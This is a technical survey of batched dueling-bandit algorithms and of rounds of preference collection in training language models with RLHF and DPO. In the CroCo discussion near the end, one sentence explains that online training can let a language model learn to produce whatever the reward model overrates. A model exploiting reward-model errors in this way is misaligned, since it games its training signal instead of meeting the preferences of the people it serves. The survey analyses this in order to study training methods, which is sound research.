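For 1,000 arms and δ = 0.05, the first pass takes about 192 duels per arm, or 192,000 in total, but the binary search scores only about ten arms. The algorithm can tolerate some sorting mistakes because it classifies an arm without scoring it only if the arm is clearly separated from the boundary.

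Write H_D for the sum of the inverse squared gaps in the arms' shares of wins, and H_S(m) for the sum of the inverse squared distances from the threshold over the m arms closest to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rank-Search classifies every arm correctly, using at most order

$$H_D\log\frac{K\log(1/\gamma^*)}{\delta}\ \text{duels} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_S(m)\log\frac{m\log(1/\Delta^*)}{\delta}\ \text{scores}$$

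where γ\* is the smallest gap in shares of wins, Δ\* the smallest distance from the threshold, and m is now the number of arms the algorithm scores, of order log K log(1/γ\*). A method that uses only scores has to pay for all K arms.

In examples where most means are close to 0 or 1 and few are near the threshold of 0.5, Rank-Search needs order log² K scores, while any method without duels needs at least order K. For a million arms, log² K is about 400. Rank-Search also needs roughly as many duels as a method without duels would need scores, so it saves money only if a duel costs less than a score.

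The guarantee requires every arm above the threshold to have a higher Borda score than every arm below it, but preferences within each group can be arbitrary, even cyclic. Ties are a greater problem because arm i's gap in H_D is large only if another arm on the same side of the threshold lies well between arm i and the other side. If several arms above the threshold tie for the lowest Borda score in that group, some gaps are zero and the bound on duels becomes infinite, even if all these arms are far above the threshold.

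Rank-Search also uses many rounds. All duels in one pass fit into a single round because opponents are random, but the binary search chooses each arm after seeing the result for the previous one. For 1,000 arms, the search takes about ten rounds per pass, even if the learner fixes the number of scores per arm in advance. The learner could search in two rounds by scoring 31 evenly spaced arms at once, then the 30 or so that lie between the two arms on either side of the boundary, but it would have to score about 60 arms instead of ten.

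## Pairwise comparisons in a limited number of batches, 2022

Duels are harder to plan in advance than scores. With a hundred arms, scoring every arm ten times takes 1,000 queries, but dueling every pair ten times takes 49,500. Most of these duels match two mediocre arms, so they add regret without showing which arm is best. Duels against the best arm would be far more useful, but that arm is unknown at the start.

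A learner that sees each result immediately can change opponents after every comparison. RUCB, the algorithm from *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, matches a likely winner against the arm that currently seems most likely to beat it. RMED, another sequential algorithm, also looks for the opponent most likely to show that an arm is weak. A learner that works in batches must choose all the opponents for a batch before it begins. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, Agarwal and colleagues give four algorithms for this problem. One compares all pairs of arms, and the other three compare the arms with a small random sample of them.

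### Comparing every pair

The all-pairs algorithm, PCOMP, requires only that a Condorcet winner exists. Write q for $T^{1/B}$. In round r, the algorithm works like this:

1. It lets every pair of surviving arms duel $q^r$ times, rounded down.
2. It calculates each arm's share of wins against each opponent, using only the duels from this round.
3. It deletes every arm that has lost to some opponent by a clear margin, meaning that the opponent's share of wins is above $\tfrac12 + \gamma_r$, where

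$$\gamma_r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2q^r}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{6TK^2B}$$

4. It goes on to round r + 1 with the remaining arms, until it has used all T steps. If only one arm remains, that arm duels itself.

Suppose there are four arms with these chances that the row beats the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |
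| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | – | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner, and the other arms have dueling gaps of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.20. SST fails, because arm 3 beats arm 4 by more than arm 1 does. With a million steps and three rounds, q is 100, and a typical run might look like this:

| Round | Duels per pair | Share of wins needed to delete an opponent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
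| 1 | 100 | 0.812 | Arm 3 wins 91 duels against arm 4, which drops out |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.531 | Arm 1 wins 6,480 duels against arm 3, which drops out |
| 3 | up to 1,000,000 | 0.503 | Arms 1 and 2 duel until the steps run out |

In the first round, arm 1 wins only about 70 of its duels against arm 4, too few to delete arm 4, but arm 3 deletes it. In the second round, arm 1 wins about 5,200 of 10,000 duels against arm 2, but would need more than 5,312 to delete it.

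The regret is about 56 in the first round, 1,700 in the second and 9,694 in the third. The third round adds so much regret because it consists of 969,400 duels between arms 1 and 2, and the learner can no longer use their results. Committing to whichever arm is ahead after the second round would give much lower regret, since arm 2 would be ahead only about once in 32,000 runs. With six rounds instead of three, PCOMP typically deletes arm 2 after the fifth round, and the total regret falls from about 11,450 to about 1,330.

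### Why all pairs cost a factor of K

The regret bound for PCOMP follows from a short argument:

1. Any one share of wins differs from the true probability by more than $\gamma_r$ with probability at most 2δ. There are few enough pairs and rounds that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, no share is ever off by more than this. If one is, the regret is at most T, which adds at most 1 to the expected regret.
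2. If all shares are accurate, the best arm always survives, because no opponent's true chance against it exceeds one half.
3. If arm j survives round r, its gap $\varepsilon_j$ to the best arm is at most $2\gamma_r$. Rearranging this gives $q^r \le 2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon_j^2$.
4. Arm j takes part in at most one more round, which is q times as long. In total, it therefore duels the best arm at most about $2q \cdot q^r$ times.
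5. It duels each of the other survivors just as often, so it takes part in at most K times as many duels. Each of them adds $\varepsilon_j/2$ to the regret.

Multiplying these figures and adding up the arms gives

$$R_T \le 1 + 2K\,T^{1/B}\log(6TK^2B)\sum_{j:\,\varepsilon_j>0}\frac{1}{\varepsilon_j}$$

Agarwal and colleagues state the bound with a constant of 3 and without the 1. The factor $T^{1/B}$ arises, as it does for scores, because a learner may discover one batch too late that an arm is poor. The sum over the gaps also appears in the bound of Esfandiari and colleagues for scores. The factor K is new and comes from the fifth step, in which an arm duels all the survivors although only its duels with the best arm count in the proof.

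For the four arms above, the stated bound is about 1.4 million, but the worst possible choices would give a regret of only 200,000.

The bound is of order $K^2T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$, where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With $B=\log T$ rounds, $T^{1/B}$ is a constant, so the bound grows as $K^2\log T$. Ignoring the gaps, the best sequential algorithms have regret of order $K\log T$ plus a $K^2$ term that doesn't depend on $T$. With a hundred arms and enough steps, PCOMP's bound is about a hundred times as large as theirs.

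### Comparing arms with a small seed set

If SST and STI hold, a learner can avoid most of these duels. The algorithm SCOMP puts each arm into a "seed set" with probability $1/\sqrt K$. In round r, every surviving arm duels every seed $q^r$ times, and SCOMP deletes any arm that loses to a seed by more than $3\gamma_r$. With 10,000 arms, there are about 100 seeds, so SCOMP compares about a million pairs in the first round, while PCOMP compares almost 50 million.

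The seeds may all be too poor to separate the good arms from each other. The test for this is whether some arm beats every seed by more than $3\gamma_r$. If one does, SCOMP keeps only the arms that beat every seed by more than $\gamma_r$ and runs PCOMP on them, starting with a repeat of round r. Under SST, the best arm beats each seed by at least as much as any other arm does, so it is among those that remain. The remaining arms all rank above the best seed. Since each arm has a chance of $1/\sqrt K$ of being a seed, there are on average at most $\sqrt K$ arms above the best seed, or 100 out of 10,000, which is few enough for PCOMP to compare all pairs.

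STI is necessary for the rounds before this switch. Suppose arm j has survived and no arm has clearly beaten all the seeds. Then the best arm beats the best seed by at most $4\gamma_r$, and the best seed beats arm j by at most $4\gamma_r$. By STI, the best arm beats arm j by at most $8\gamma_r$. Without STI, arm j could be much worse than the best arm even though both are close to the best seed.

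The limit of $8\gamma_r$ is four times as wide as the one for PCOMP, so a poor arm may take part in 16 times as many duels per opponent before SCOMP deletes it. Based on the constants in the two proofs, SCOMP's bound is smaller than PCOMP's only if there are more than about 1,000 arms.

SCOMP2 reduces the number of opponents to one, but it needs two rounds for every level of precision. In the first round, the seeds duel each other, and the algorithm picks one that no other seed has clearly beaten. In the second, this candidate duels all the surviving arms. About $\sqrt K$ seeds form roughly K/2 pairs, so both rounds take on the order of K duels per repetition. The bound has an extra factor of B because the algorithm may choose a different candidate at each of up to B levels, and each candidate takes part in up to K duels per repetition.

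The longer version of the paper adds a recursive algorithm, R-SCOMP, which uses about $K^\eta$ seeds, where η is less than one half. When all the seeds are poor, it draws new seeds from the arms that beat them instead of immediately switching to PCOMP. It can do this up to m times, repeating one round each time.

The next table lists the bounds for all four algorithms, without constants. E is the sum of the $1/\varepsilon_j$, and the last column gives the worst case when no gap is smaller than $\varepsilon_{\min}$. PCOMP needs only a Condorcet winner, and the others need SST and STI.

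| Algorithm | Rounds | Regret for given gaps | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCOMP | $B$ | $K\,T^{1/B}\log T \cdot E$ | $K^2\,T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$ |
| SCOMP | $B+1$ | $\sqrt K\,T^{1/B}\log T \cdot E$ | $K^{3/2}\,T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$ |
| SCOMP2 | $2B+1$ | – | $K B\,T^{1/B}\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$ |
| R-SCOMP | $B+m$ | $(mK^\eta + K^{(1-\eta)^m})\,T^{1/B}\log T \cdot E$ | K times this factor, with $1/\varepsilon_{\min}$ in place of E |

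SCOMP can also reach a worst case of order $K^{4/3}$ if it uses about $K^{1/3}$ seeds.

These bounds are hard to compare because B means something different in each row. Suppose every algorithm may use 13 rounds for a million steps. B is then 13 for PCOMP, 12 for SCOMP, 10 for R-SCOMP with m = 3, and only 6 for SCOMP2. The worst cases, in units of $\log T/\varepsilon_{\min}$ and with all constants set to one, are:

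| Algorithm | 100 arms | 10,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| PCOMP | 28,900 | 289 million |
| SCOMP | 3,160 | 3.2 million |
| SCOMP2 | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| R-SCOMP (m = 3) | 1,740 | 760,000 |

With 100 arms, SCOMP2 performs worse than SCOMP because it uses up its rounds twice as fast. It does better only with several hundred arms.

For R-SCOMP, the exponent of K falls from 0.5 with one level of seeds to 0.39 with two, 0.32 with three, 0.25 with five and 0.17 with ten. But the bound also contains a factor of m, the number of levels. For 1,000 arms, the expression in brackets is about 63 for one level, 42 for two, 36 for three, 33 for five and 34 for ten, so using more than five levels doesn't help.

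### How much of the bound is unavoidable

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm with B rounds, there is a problem that satisfies SST and STI in which its regret is at least of order

$$\frac{K\,T^{1/B}}{B^2\,\varepsilon_{\min}}$$

The proof adapts Gao and colleagues' argument for scores, and it covers algorithms that choose their batch sizes during learning. In the basic problems, one arm beats all the others by the same margin, and the others are evenly matched. The theorem has a factor of B² in the denominator, but the last step of the proof gives B³. The difference matters little because B is at most of order log T.

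The lower bound shows that the factor $T^{1/B}$ and one factor of K are unavoidable, even if the arms have a consistent order. A learner therefore needs at least about log T/log log T rounds to keep its regret at K/ε_min times a power of log T.

Apart from powers of B and log T, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of K for PCOMP and $\sqrt K$ for SCOMP, or $K^{1/3}$ for SCOMP with the smaller seed set. SCOMP2 has the right dependence on K, but it uses two rounds per level, so its factor from limiting the number of rounds is almost the square of the unavoidable one. In the example with 13 rounds, SCOMP2's factor is 10, while the unavoidable factor is 2.9.

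### Catching the Condorcet winner

Seeds don't help if preferences have no consistent order, because the Condorcet winner may beat some seeds only narrowly, while an arm that loses to it may beat every seed clearly. PCOMP still works, but its regret grows with K² log T. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) removes the K² from the part of the regret that grows with T.

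An obvious approach is to search for the winner first and then commit to it. But being sure enough to commit, with a probability of error around 1/T, may take on the order of K² log T duels. If the learner commits earlier, it will sometimes be stuck with the wrong arm for the rest of the time. The new algorithm, C2B (for "Catching the Condorcet winner in Batches"), therefore acts on a guess but keeps testing it. It works as follows in each round:

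1. For every surviving arm, it lists the arms that this arm has "defeated" so far. Arm i has defeated arm j if its share of wins in all their duels exceeds one half by more than $c_{i,j}$.
2. It chooses the arm with the longest list as the candidate.
3. Every arm that the candidate has defeated duels only the candidate, $q^r$ times.
4. Every arm that the candidate has not defeated duels all the surviving arms, $q^r$ times each.
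5. It deletes any arm that has lost to another by more than $\gamma_{i,j}$.

With $N_{i,j}$ for the number of duels between i and j so far, the two margins are

$$c_{i,j} = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2K^2q^r)}{N_{i,j}}}, \qquad \gamma_{i,j} = \sqrt{\frac{\log(K^2BT)}{2N_{i,j}}}$$

The fourth step protects against a wrong candidate. Suppose five arms are ranked 1 to 5, from best to worst. Arm 2 has defeated arms 3, 4 and 5, while arm 1 has so far defeated only arm 2, so arm 2 is the candidate. If arm 1 dueled only arm 2, its list would never grow, and arm 2 would remain the candidate. But because arm 2 hasn't defeated arm 1, the fourth step makes arm 1 duel every other arm, and arm 1 soon has the longer list.

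The margin for a defeat doesn't depend on T. A defeat can be wrong, but that only affects which arms duel in the next round, and later duels can correct it. Once each pair with the best arm has had on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon_{\min}^2$ duels, up to a further logarithm, the best arm has usually defeated all the others. It is then the only opponent, so every other arm j needs on the order of $\log T/\varepsilon_j^2$ duels with it alone instead of with K arms, which removes the factor of K² from the log T term.

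A wrong defeat may also occur late. The probability that any occurs after round r falls with the square of $q^r$, while the regret up to that round grows only in proportion to $K^2q^r$. The expected regret from such delays is therefore limited to order $K^2T^{2/B}$. Together with the other two parts, this gives

$$R_T \lesssim T^{1/B}\,\frac{K^2\log K}{\varepsilon_{\min}^2}\log\frac{\log K}{\varepsilon_{\min}} + T^{2/B}K^2 + T^{1/B}\sum_{j:\,\varepsilon_j>0}\frac{\log(KT)}{\varepsilon_j}$$

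With log T rounds and fixed gaps, this is of order K² log² K + K log T. The lower bound implies that regret of this kind can't be achieved in far fewer rounds.

The term $T^{2/B}K^2$ makes the regret guarantee useless when there are only a few rounds. With 100 arms and a million steps, the term is 100 million for three rounds and a million for six, but no algorithm's regret can exceed half a million.

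C2B's advantage over PCOMP also requires a very large T. C2B's third step applies only to arms that the candidate has defeated but the algorithm has not yet deleted. There are no such arms if the margin for a defeat is wider than the margin for deletion, and with the formulas above it is wider unless $BT$ exceeds $16K^6(q^r)^4$. With log T rounds, T must exceed about 11 million for ten arms and about six trillion for a hundred. With a smaller T, C2B compares all pairs of surviving arms as PCOMP does, but also uses the results of earlier rounds.

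Sequential algorithms can avoid K². *Versatile Dueling Bandits* achieves a regret of order log T times the sum of the $1/\varepsilon_j$ by having two bandit algorithms play each other, as in Sparring. Agarwal and colleagues explain that this approach doesn't work in batches, because each of the two algorithms needs a guarantee against adversarial rewards, which isn't possible in a few rounds.

### Tests on rankings, sushi and elections

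The experiments in *Batched Dueling Bandits* use four problems:

- **Six rankers:** the six ranking functions from the search engine of a preprint archive
- **Sushi:** the 16 most popular types from a survey on 100 types of sushi
- **Bradley-Terry:** 100 arms with random strengths between 0 and 1
- **Hard case:** 100 arms, one of which beats all the others by the same random margin while the others are evenly matched

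Agarwal and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times for 100,000 steps, with B = 16, and compared the average regret with that of RUCB, RMED and Beat the Mean, the sequential algorithm of Yue and Joachims. SCOMP2 performed about as well as RMED, the strongest of the three, on all four problems. It had lower regret than RUCB on three problems and than Beat the Mean on all four. PCOMP and SCOMP clearly did better than Beat the Mean on the rankers and the sushi data, but they did much worse with 100 arms, as expected from their dependence on K.

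They also ran SCOMP2 with B set to 2, 8 and 16. Regret fell as B increased, and on the Bradley-Terry problem with B = 16 it was almost identical to RMED's. SCOMP2 uses up to 2B + 1 rounds, so these settings allow up to 5, 17 and 33 rounds, all far fewer than 100,000.

The tested algorithms didn't use the deletion rules from the theorems. They used a rule based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how strongly the results contradict an even match, because it worked much better in practice. The paper gives this rule's threshold as log(Tδ) with δ = 1/(TK²), which makes the threshold negative. An arm would then drop out as soon as it was behind in any pairing, so the formula is presumably a misprint.

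The experiments on C2B cover more real data. They again include the six rankers and the sushi, and add two Irish elections, with 12 candidates in Meath and 8 in Dublin, as well as two sets of 30 ranking functions for web search. Microsoft and Yahoo provided the data behind these last two sets, which ran for a million steps instead of 100,000. Agarwal and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times and report the following:

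| Rounds for C2B | Against Beat the Mean | Against RUCB | Against RMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 19 (log T, rounded down) | always better | similar, except on the Yahoo data | not stated |
| 22 or 25 (six more) | always better | always better | similar, except on the Yahoo data |

C2B also beat SCOMP2 on most of the data. Where SCOMP2 was ahead, its regret was still rising at the end, while C2B's had mostly levelled off. SCOMP2's results varied from run to run, probably because they depend on which arms become seeds.

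These results are encouraging for batching in general, but they are weaker evidence for C2B's special mechanism. The problems have 6 to 30 arms, and with the published constants a defeat again requires stronger evidence than a deletion normally does. If the code used these constants, it would have compared all surviving pairs in nearly every round, and the good results would be due to the deletion rule, which adds up an arm's losses against all opponents. The theorem also doesn't cover the runs with six more rounds, because it requires q to be at least 2 and q is about 1.7 in those runs.

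All the problems in both papers have a Condorcet winner. For the elections and the web search data, the researchers selected subsets of candidates or rankers to ensure this. They suggest that future work could develop batched algorithms for problems without a Condorcet winner, where one possible goal is to find the Copeland winner.

### Choosing the k best when margins can be tiny

Regret doesn't matter when the goal is to find the k best items, but the margins between items may be too small to detect in any realistic number of duels. Agarwal, Khanna and Patil (2022) therefore accept approximate answers in *PAC Top-k Identification under SST in Limited Rounds*. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm must find a set of k items such that no item outside it beats any item inside it by ε or more. They assume SST but not STI.

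Finding the k best of n items is much harder without STI. With constant noise, or under SST and STI together, order n log k duels are enough. Under SST alone, any algorithm needs at least nk/4 duels if δ is small, however many rounds it uses. For a million items and k = 1,000, nk/4 is 250 million duels, whereas n log k is about 10 million.

The proof uses a problem in which the best item beats the worst by ε, while all other pairs are almost even, so only a direct duel between the best and worst items can identify them. The only wrong answers are sets that include the worst item but leave out the best. To return a set with confidence, the algorithm therefore has to compare most items in the set with most items outside it.

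This argument works only if δ is at most about k/(8n). A random set includes the worst item and leaves out the best with probability about k/n, so an algorithm allowed to fail more often than that could guess. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the lower bound applies only to failure probabilities up to about 0.1%.

Few rounds are enough to come close to nk. The table leaves out logarithms and a factor of 1/ε²:

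| Rounds | Order of duels | n = 1,000,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^2$ | 1 trillion |
| 2 | $nk + n^{4/3}$ | 110 million |
| 3 | $nk$ | 10 million |

A third round helps only if k is smaller than the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million items. For larger k, the two-round algorithm already needs only on the order of nk duels.

Under constant noise, a learner can split the items into neat chunks by comparing them with random pivots. This doesn't work under SST, because a pivot may be almost even with thousands of items above it, and some of these may lose clearly to the best ones. The two-round algorithm deals with this as follows:

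1. It picks random items as "anchors", roughly as many as the larger of k and $n^{1/3}$, times a logarithm. Each anchor duels every item often enough to estimate the chance of winning to within ε/4.
2. For each anchor, it collects the items that beat it by at least 3ε/4 in these results. These items all rank above the anchor, and any item whose true margin over the anchor is larger than ε is among them.
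3. It goes through the anchors from best to worst and adds each anchor's whole group of winners to the selection, as long as the selection stays smaller than k. If the results don't show which of two anchors is better, it takes the one with fewer winners first.
4. If it gets through k anchors without filling the selection, it fills the remaining places with anchors, and no second round is necessary.
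5. Otherwise, it looks for the missing items in the group that was too large to add. If this group is fairly small, all its members duel each other in the second round. If it is large, the algorithm first adds items that clearly beat an earlier anchor. If places remain, it draws on the order of k random candidates and lets them duel the rest of the group. It keeps candidates that lose to nobody by a clear margin.

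Random candidates are good enough in a large group because only a few of its members can be bad choices. If many more than $n^{2/3}$ members were bad choices, one of the anchors would probably have been among them and separated them from the better items.

With three rounds, the algorithm starts with about $\sqrt n$ anchors, again times a logarithm, or more if k is larger. In the first round, the anchors duel only each other, which takes about n duels when k is small. Only the best k anchors then duel all the items, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A mistake in choosing these k anchors does little harm. If a weaker anchor replaces a better one, the better one can't beat it by much, and under SST neither can any item ranked between the two, so none of these items joins the weaker anchor's group of winners.

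More rounds can remove only logarithmic factors. The three-round bound includes a factor of log² n, which is about 400 for a million items. With 2 log\*(n) + 4 rounds, or 14 for a million items, the factor falls to log k, which is about 3 for k = 10. Agarwal and colleagues achieve this by finding k good anchors in parallel and eliminating items in stages, as in the algorithm for biased coins.

The coin algorithm also works under SST, but it relies on gaps in Borda scores, which can be so small that it needs on the order of n³ duels. The 2022 paper leaves open whether few rounds and few duels are also enough under conditions weaker than SST.

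## Rounds of preference collection in training language models, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of the agents' behaviour, and developers of language models later adopted the method. Developers sample answers from the current model, collect preferences between pairs of them, update the model, and sample again. The model writes different answers after every update, so each round of preference collection compares new answers, whereas a dueling bandit algorithm compares arms from the same set in every round.

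For the update, developers usually fit a reward model to the preferences and then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model before preference training. With r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, they look for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

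The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to programming questions: code alone (A), code with a short comment (B) and code with a full explanation (C). With β = 0.1 and some invented rewards, training changes the model like this:

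| Kind of answer | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| B | 0.34 | 9% | 30% |
| C | 0.63 | 1% | 60% |

### One dataset, a few rounds, or new answers at every step

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when a judge compares two answers, so DPO can fit the language model directly to pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It minimises the sum of

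$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, C's share grows by a factor of 60 and A's shrinks by a factor of 9. For a pair in which C beats A, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × (log 60 + log 9) = 0.63, which equals the difference between the two rewards.

DPO can run offline, on one fixed dataset. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, write that most RLHF systems are offline. A recent example is *OffSeeker* (2026), a method for training research agents that uses a single round to avoid the cost of online training. The starting model attempts each task several times, and the developers pair the two best attempts with the two worst. After filtering, they train on about 21,000 pairs.

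Iterative DPO alternates a few times between collecting preference labels on the model's answers and training on them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) likens it to the online RLHF used to train Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2, where developers also collected labels on new batches of answers from the updated model.

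Online DPO collects new pairs at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The reward model replaces human judges because people can't judge answers that quickly. A training run can therefore have thousands of rounds of sampling but only one round of human judgment.

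### Why preferences on old answers go out of date

After training, the model in the example mostly writes answers of kinds B and C. To improve it further, developers need to know how these two compare. With the rewards above, judges prefer C to B only 57% of the time, so by the inverse-square rule it takes roughly 190 duels to see the difference. Only 0.18% of pairs from the old model compare B with C, so getting 190 of these duels takes about 107,000 pairs. For the new model the share is 36%, so about 540 pairs are enough.

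Researchers call the underlying quantity coverage, and they define it in several ways. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, take the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the models of interest and its probability in the dataset:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\ \frac{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_2(y_2\mid x)}{\mu_1(y_1\mid x)\,\mu_2(y_2\mid x)}$$

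Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second answers in the data. A large C means poor coverage. If we treat each kind of answer as a single arm, the worst case is a pair of C answers, with a ratio of (0.60/0.01)² = 3,600.

Kim and colleagues use a milder definition based on features of the answers. For each feature or combination of features, they divide its variation among the target model's answers by its variation among the sampled ones, and the coefficient is the largest ratio. They use variation because a duel between two answers with the same features doesn't help estimate what the features are worth. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer has a full explanation. Exactly one answer has it in 2% of the old pairs and 48% of the new pairs, so the coefficient is 24.

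### What controlled comparisons found

The newest controlled comparison suggests that better coverage only partly explains why repeated sampling helps. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained small Pythia language models on the same starting data with offline DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO. A larger "golden" reward model, used in place of people, labelled the original pairs and later evaluated the results.

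In their version of iterative DPO, the developers fit a preference model once, to the original pairs. In each round, this model picks the best and worst of several new answers, and DPO trains on those. The golden model never labels the new answers, so the three rounds of sampling rely on a single round of outside judgment.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their own offline method, DP3O. It fits the same kind of preference model but uses it only to estimate how likely each preference in the original data was. A pair that the model considers a 60:40 decision then has less influence than a 95:5 one. The table gives results for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset:

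| Method | Training time | Win rate, accurate labels | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 h | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 h | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 h | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With accurate labels, iterative DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, but only after its third round. After the second round, its average win rate was 61.8%, slightly below offline DPO's. Each round typically uses a different part of the prompts, so the models from early rounds had also been trained on fewer prompts.

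The advantage is surprising because a preference model can't contain more information about the judges than the data it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to how easy the two kinds of model are to fit. Their preference model adds a single linear layer that turns the network's internal state into one number. DPO expresses the same preferences through the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which gives it far more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO-style model memorised them, but the separate preference model couldn't. The preference model was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

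DP3O closes about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without sampling any new answers. The rest may come from better coverage or from the clearer contrast between the best and worst of several answers, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, although it is almost five percentage points lower. On two larger models, DP3O beat DPO by 2.5 and 1.1 points on a standard chat benchmark that adjusts for answer length, but that test didn't include an iterative method.

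The last column shows that repeated sampling can make the language model worse when the preference model is inaccurate. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model learns little, and each round trains the language model on more of the preference model's mistakes. The language model's win rate against the starting model fell from 24% after the first round to 17% after the third.

Online training can do worse than offline training even with a good general-purpose reward model. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models on their own answers across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO with the same external reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated more. The proposed explanation is that online training lets the language model learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, while an offline dataset fixes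 the scores before training starts. This fits the results with flipped labels, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, report steady gains from each round of on-policy DPO, which trains on pairs of answers from the current model. New answers therefore seem to help as long as the judge remains reliable on them.

### How each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues explain these gains with a feedback effect. Each batch of preferences moves the model closer to the target, which is the best model under the penalty. The model's answers then become more like the target's, so the next batch has better coverage and moves the model even closer.

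Write e_k for the distance between the parameters of the model and those of the target after k rounds, and C(e) for the worst coverage within distance e of the target. If every batch has n pairs, then up to logarithms

$$e_{k+1}^2\ \lesssim\ \text{constant}\times\frac{C(e_k)}{n}$$

For a rough example, suppose the model starts at distance 3, C(e) takes its largest possible value of e to the power 2e_k, or about 400 at the start, and the first batch halves the distance. The formula then gives:

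| Batches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A learner that takes all four batches from the starting model reaches only 0.75 and would need about 330 batches to reach 0.08.

In the worst case, a learner that samples only from the starting model needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs to get within distance ε of the target, where C is the coverage at the starting distance R. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each using on the order of C or R²/ε² pairs, whichever is larger. This guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are bounded and linear in known features. It also assumes that the model can represent the target and that the target's answers vary in every feature.

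More rounds don't shrink the first batch, which has to contain on the order of C pairs in either case. If the starting model almost never gives good answers, many answers have to be sampled before a good one appears. Data from a different model with better coverage would help.

The number of pairs can vary between rounds. If coverage improves fast enough near the target, a learner can start with a large batch, shrink the following ones, and finish with another large batch for precision. This takes about log R rounds, however small ε is.

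Repeated training also requires a choice of reference model. Some methods penalise distance from the previous round's model instead of the original one. The exponentials then multiply, so k rounds with the same rewards have the same effect as one round with 1/k of the penalty. In the example, C answers outnumber B answers by two to one after the first round, about 37 to one after the second and 670 to one after the third. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original reference model or correcting the rewards for what the model has already learned.

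### Choosing which pairs to send out

A learner can also improve coverage by choosing its pairs deliberately. Kim and colleagues propose a method with only two rounds, in which half of the answers come from the current model and half from a fixed plan. The plan is a version of a G-optimal design, a classical tool for planning experiments, and spreads the answers over the feature space to make the least certain prediction as accurate as possible. With d features, order dR²/ε² pairs per round are enough, whatever the starting model's coverage. Accuracy here is measured with more weight on features that vary among the target's answers.

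The result shows that a well-planned first round can replace many later ones, but it is hard to apply to a language model. For every prompt, the learner has to solve a design problem over all possible answers and then obtain answers with the chosen features.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* chooses only among trajectories, or records of an agent's behaviour, that it has already collected. Its batched algorithm works as follows:

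1. It estimates the reward function from all preferences so far and adds random noise to the estimate, so that it sometimes tries behaviour that looks slightly worse.
2. It trains a policy for this noisy reward function and records one trajectory from it and one from a comparison policy.
3. It repeats this without asking anybody until the recorded pairs would multiply its information by a factor of 1 + g, where the determinant of a matrix of feature differences measures information.
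4. It picks the most informative pair, then the pair that adds most to it, and so on. It stops when the chosen pairs contain as much information as asking about every recorded pair once, or when it has used up its allowance of queries.
5. It sends the chosen pairs to annotators together and updates its estimate.

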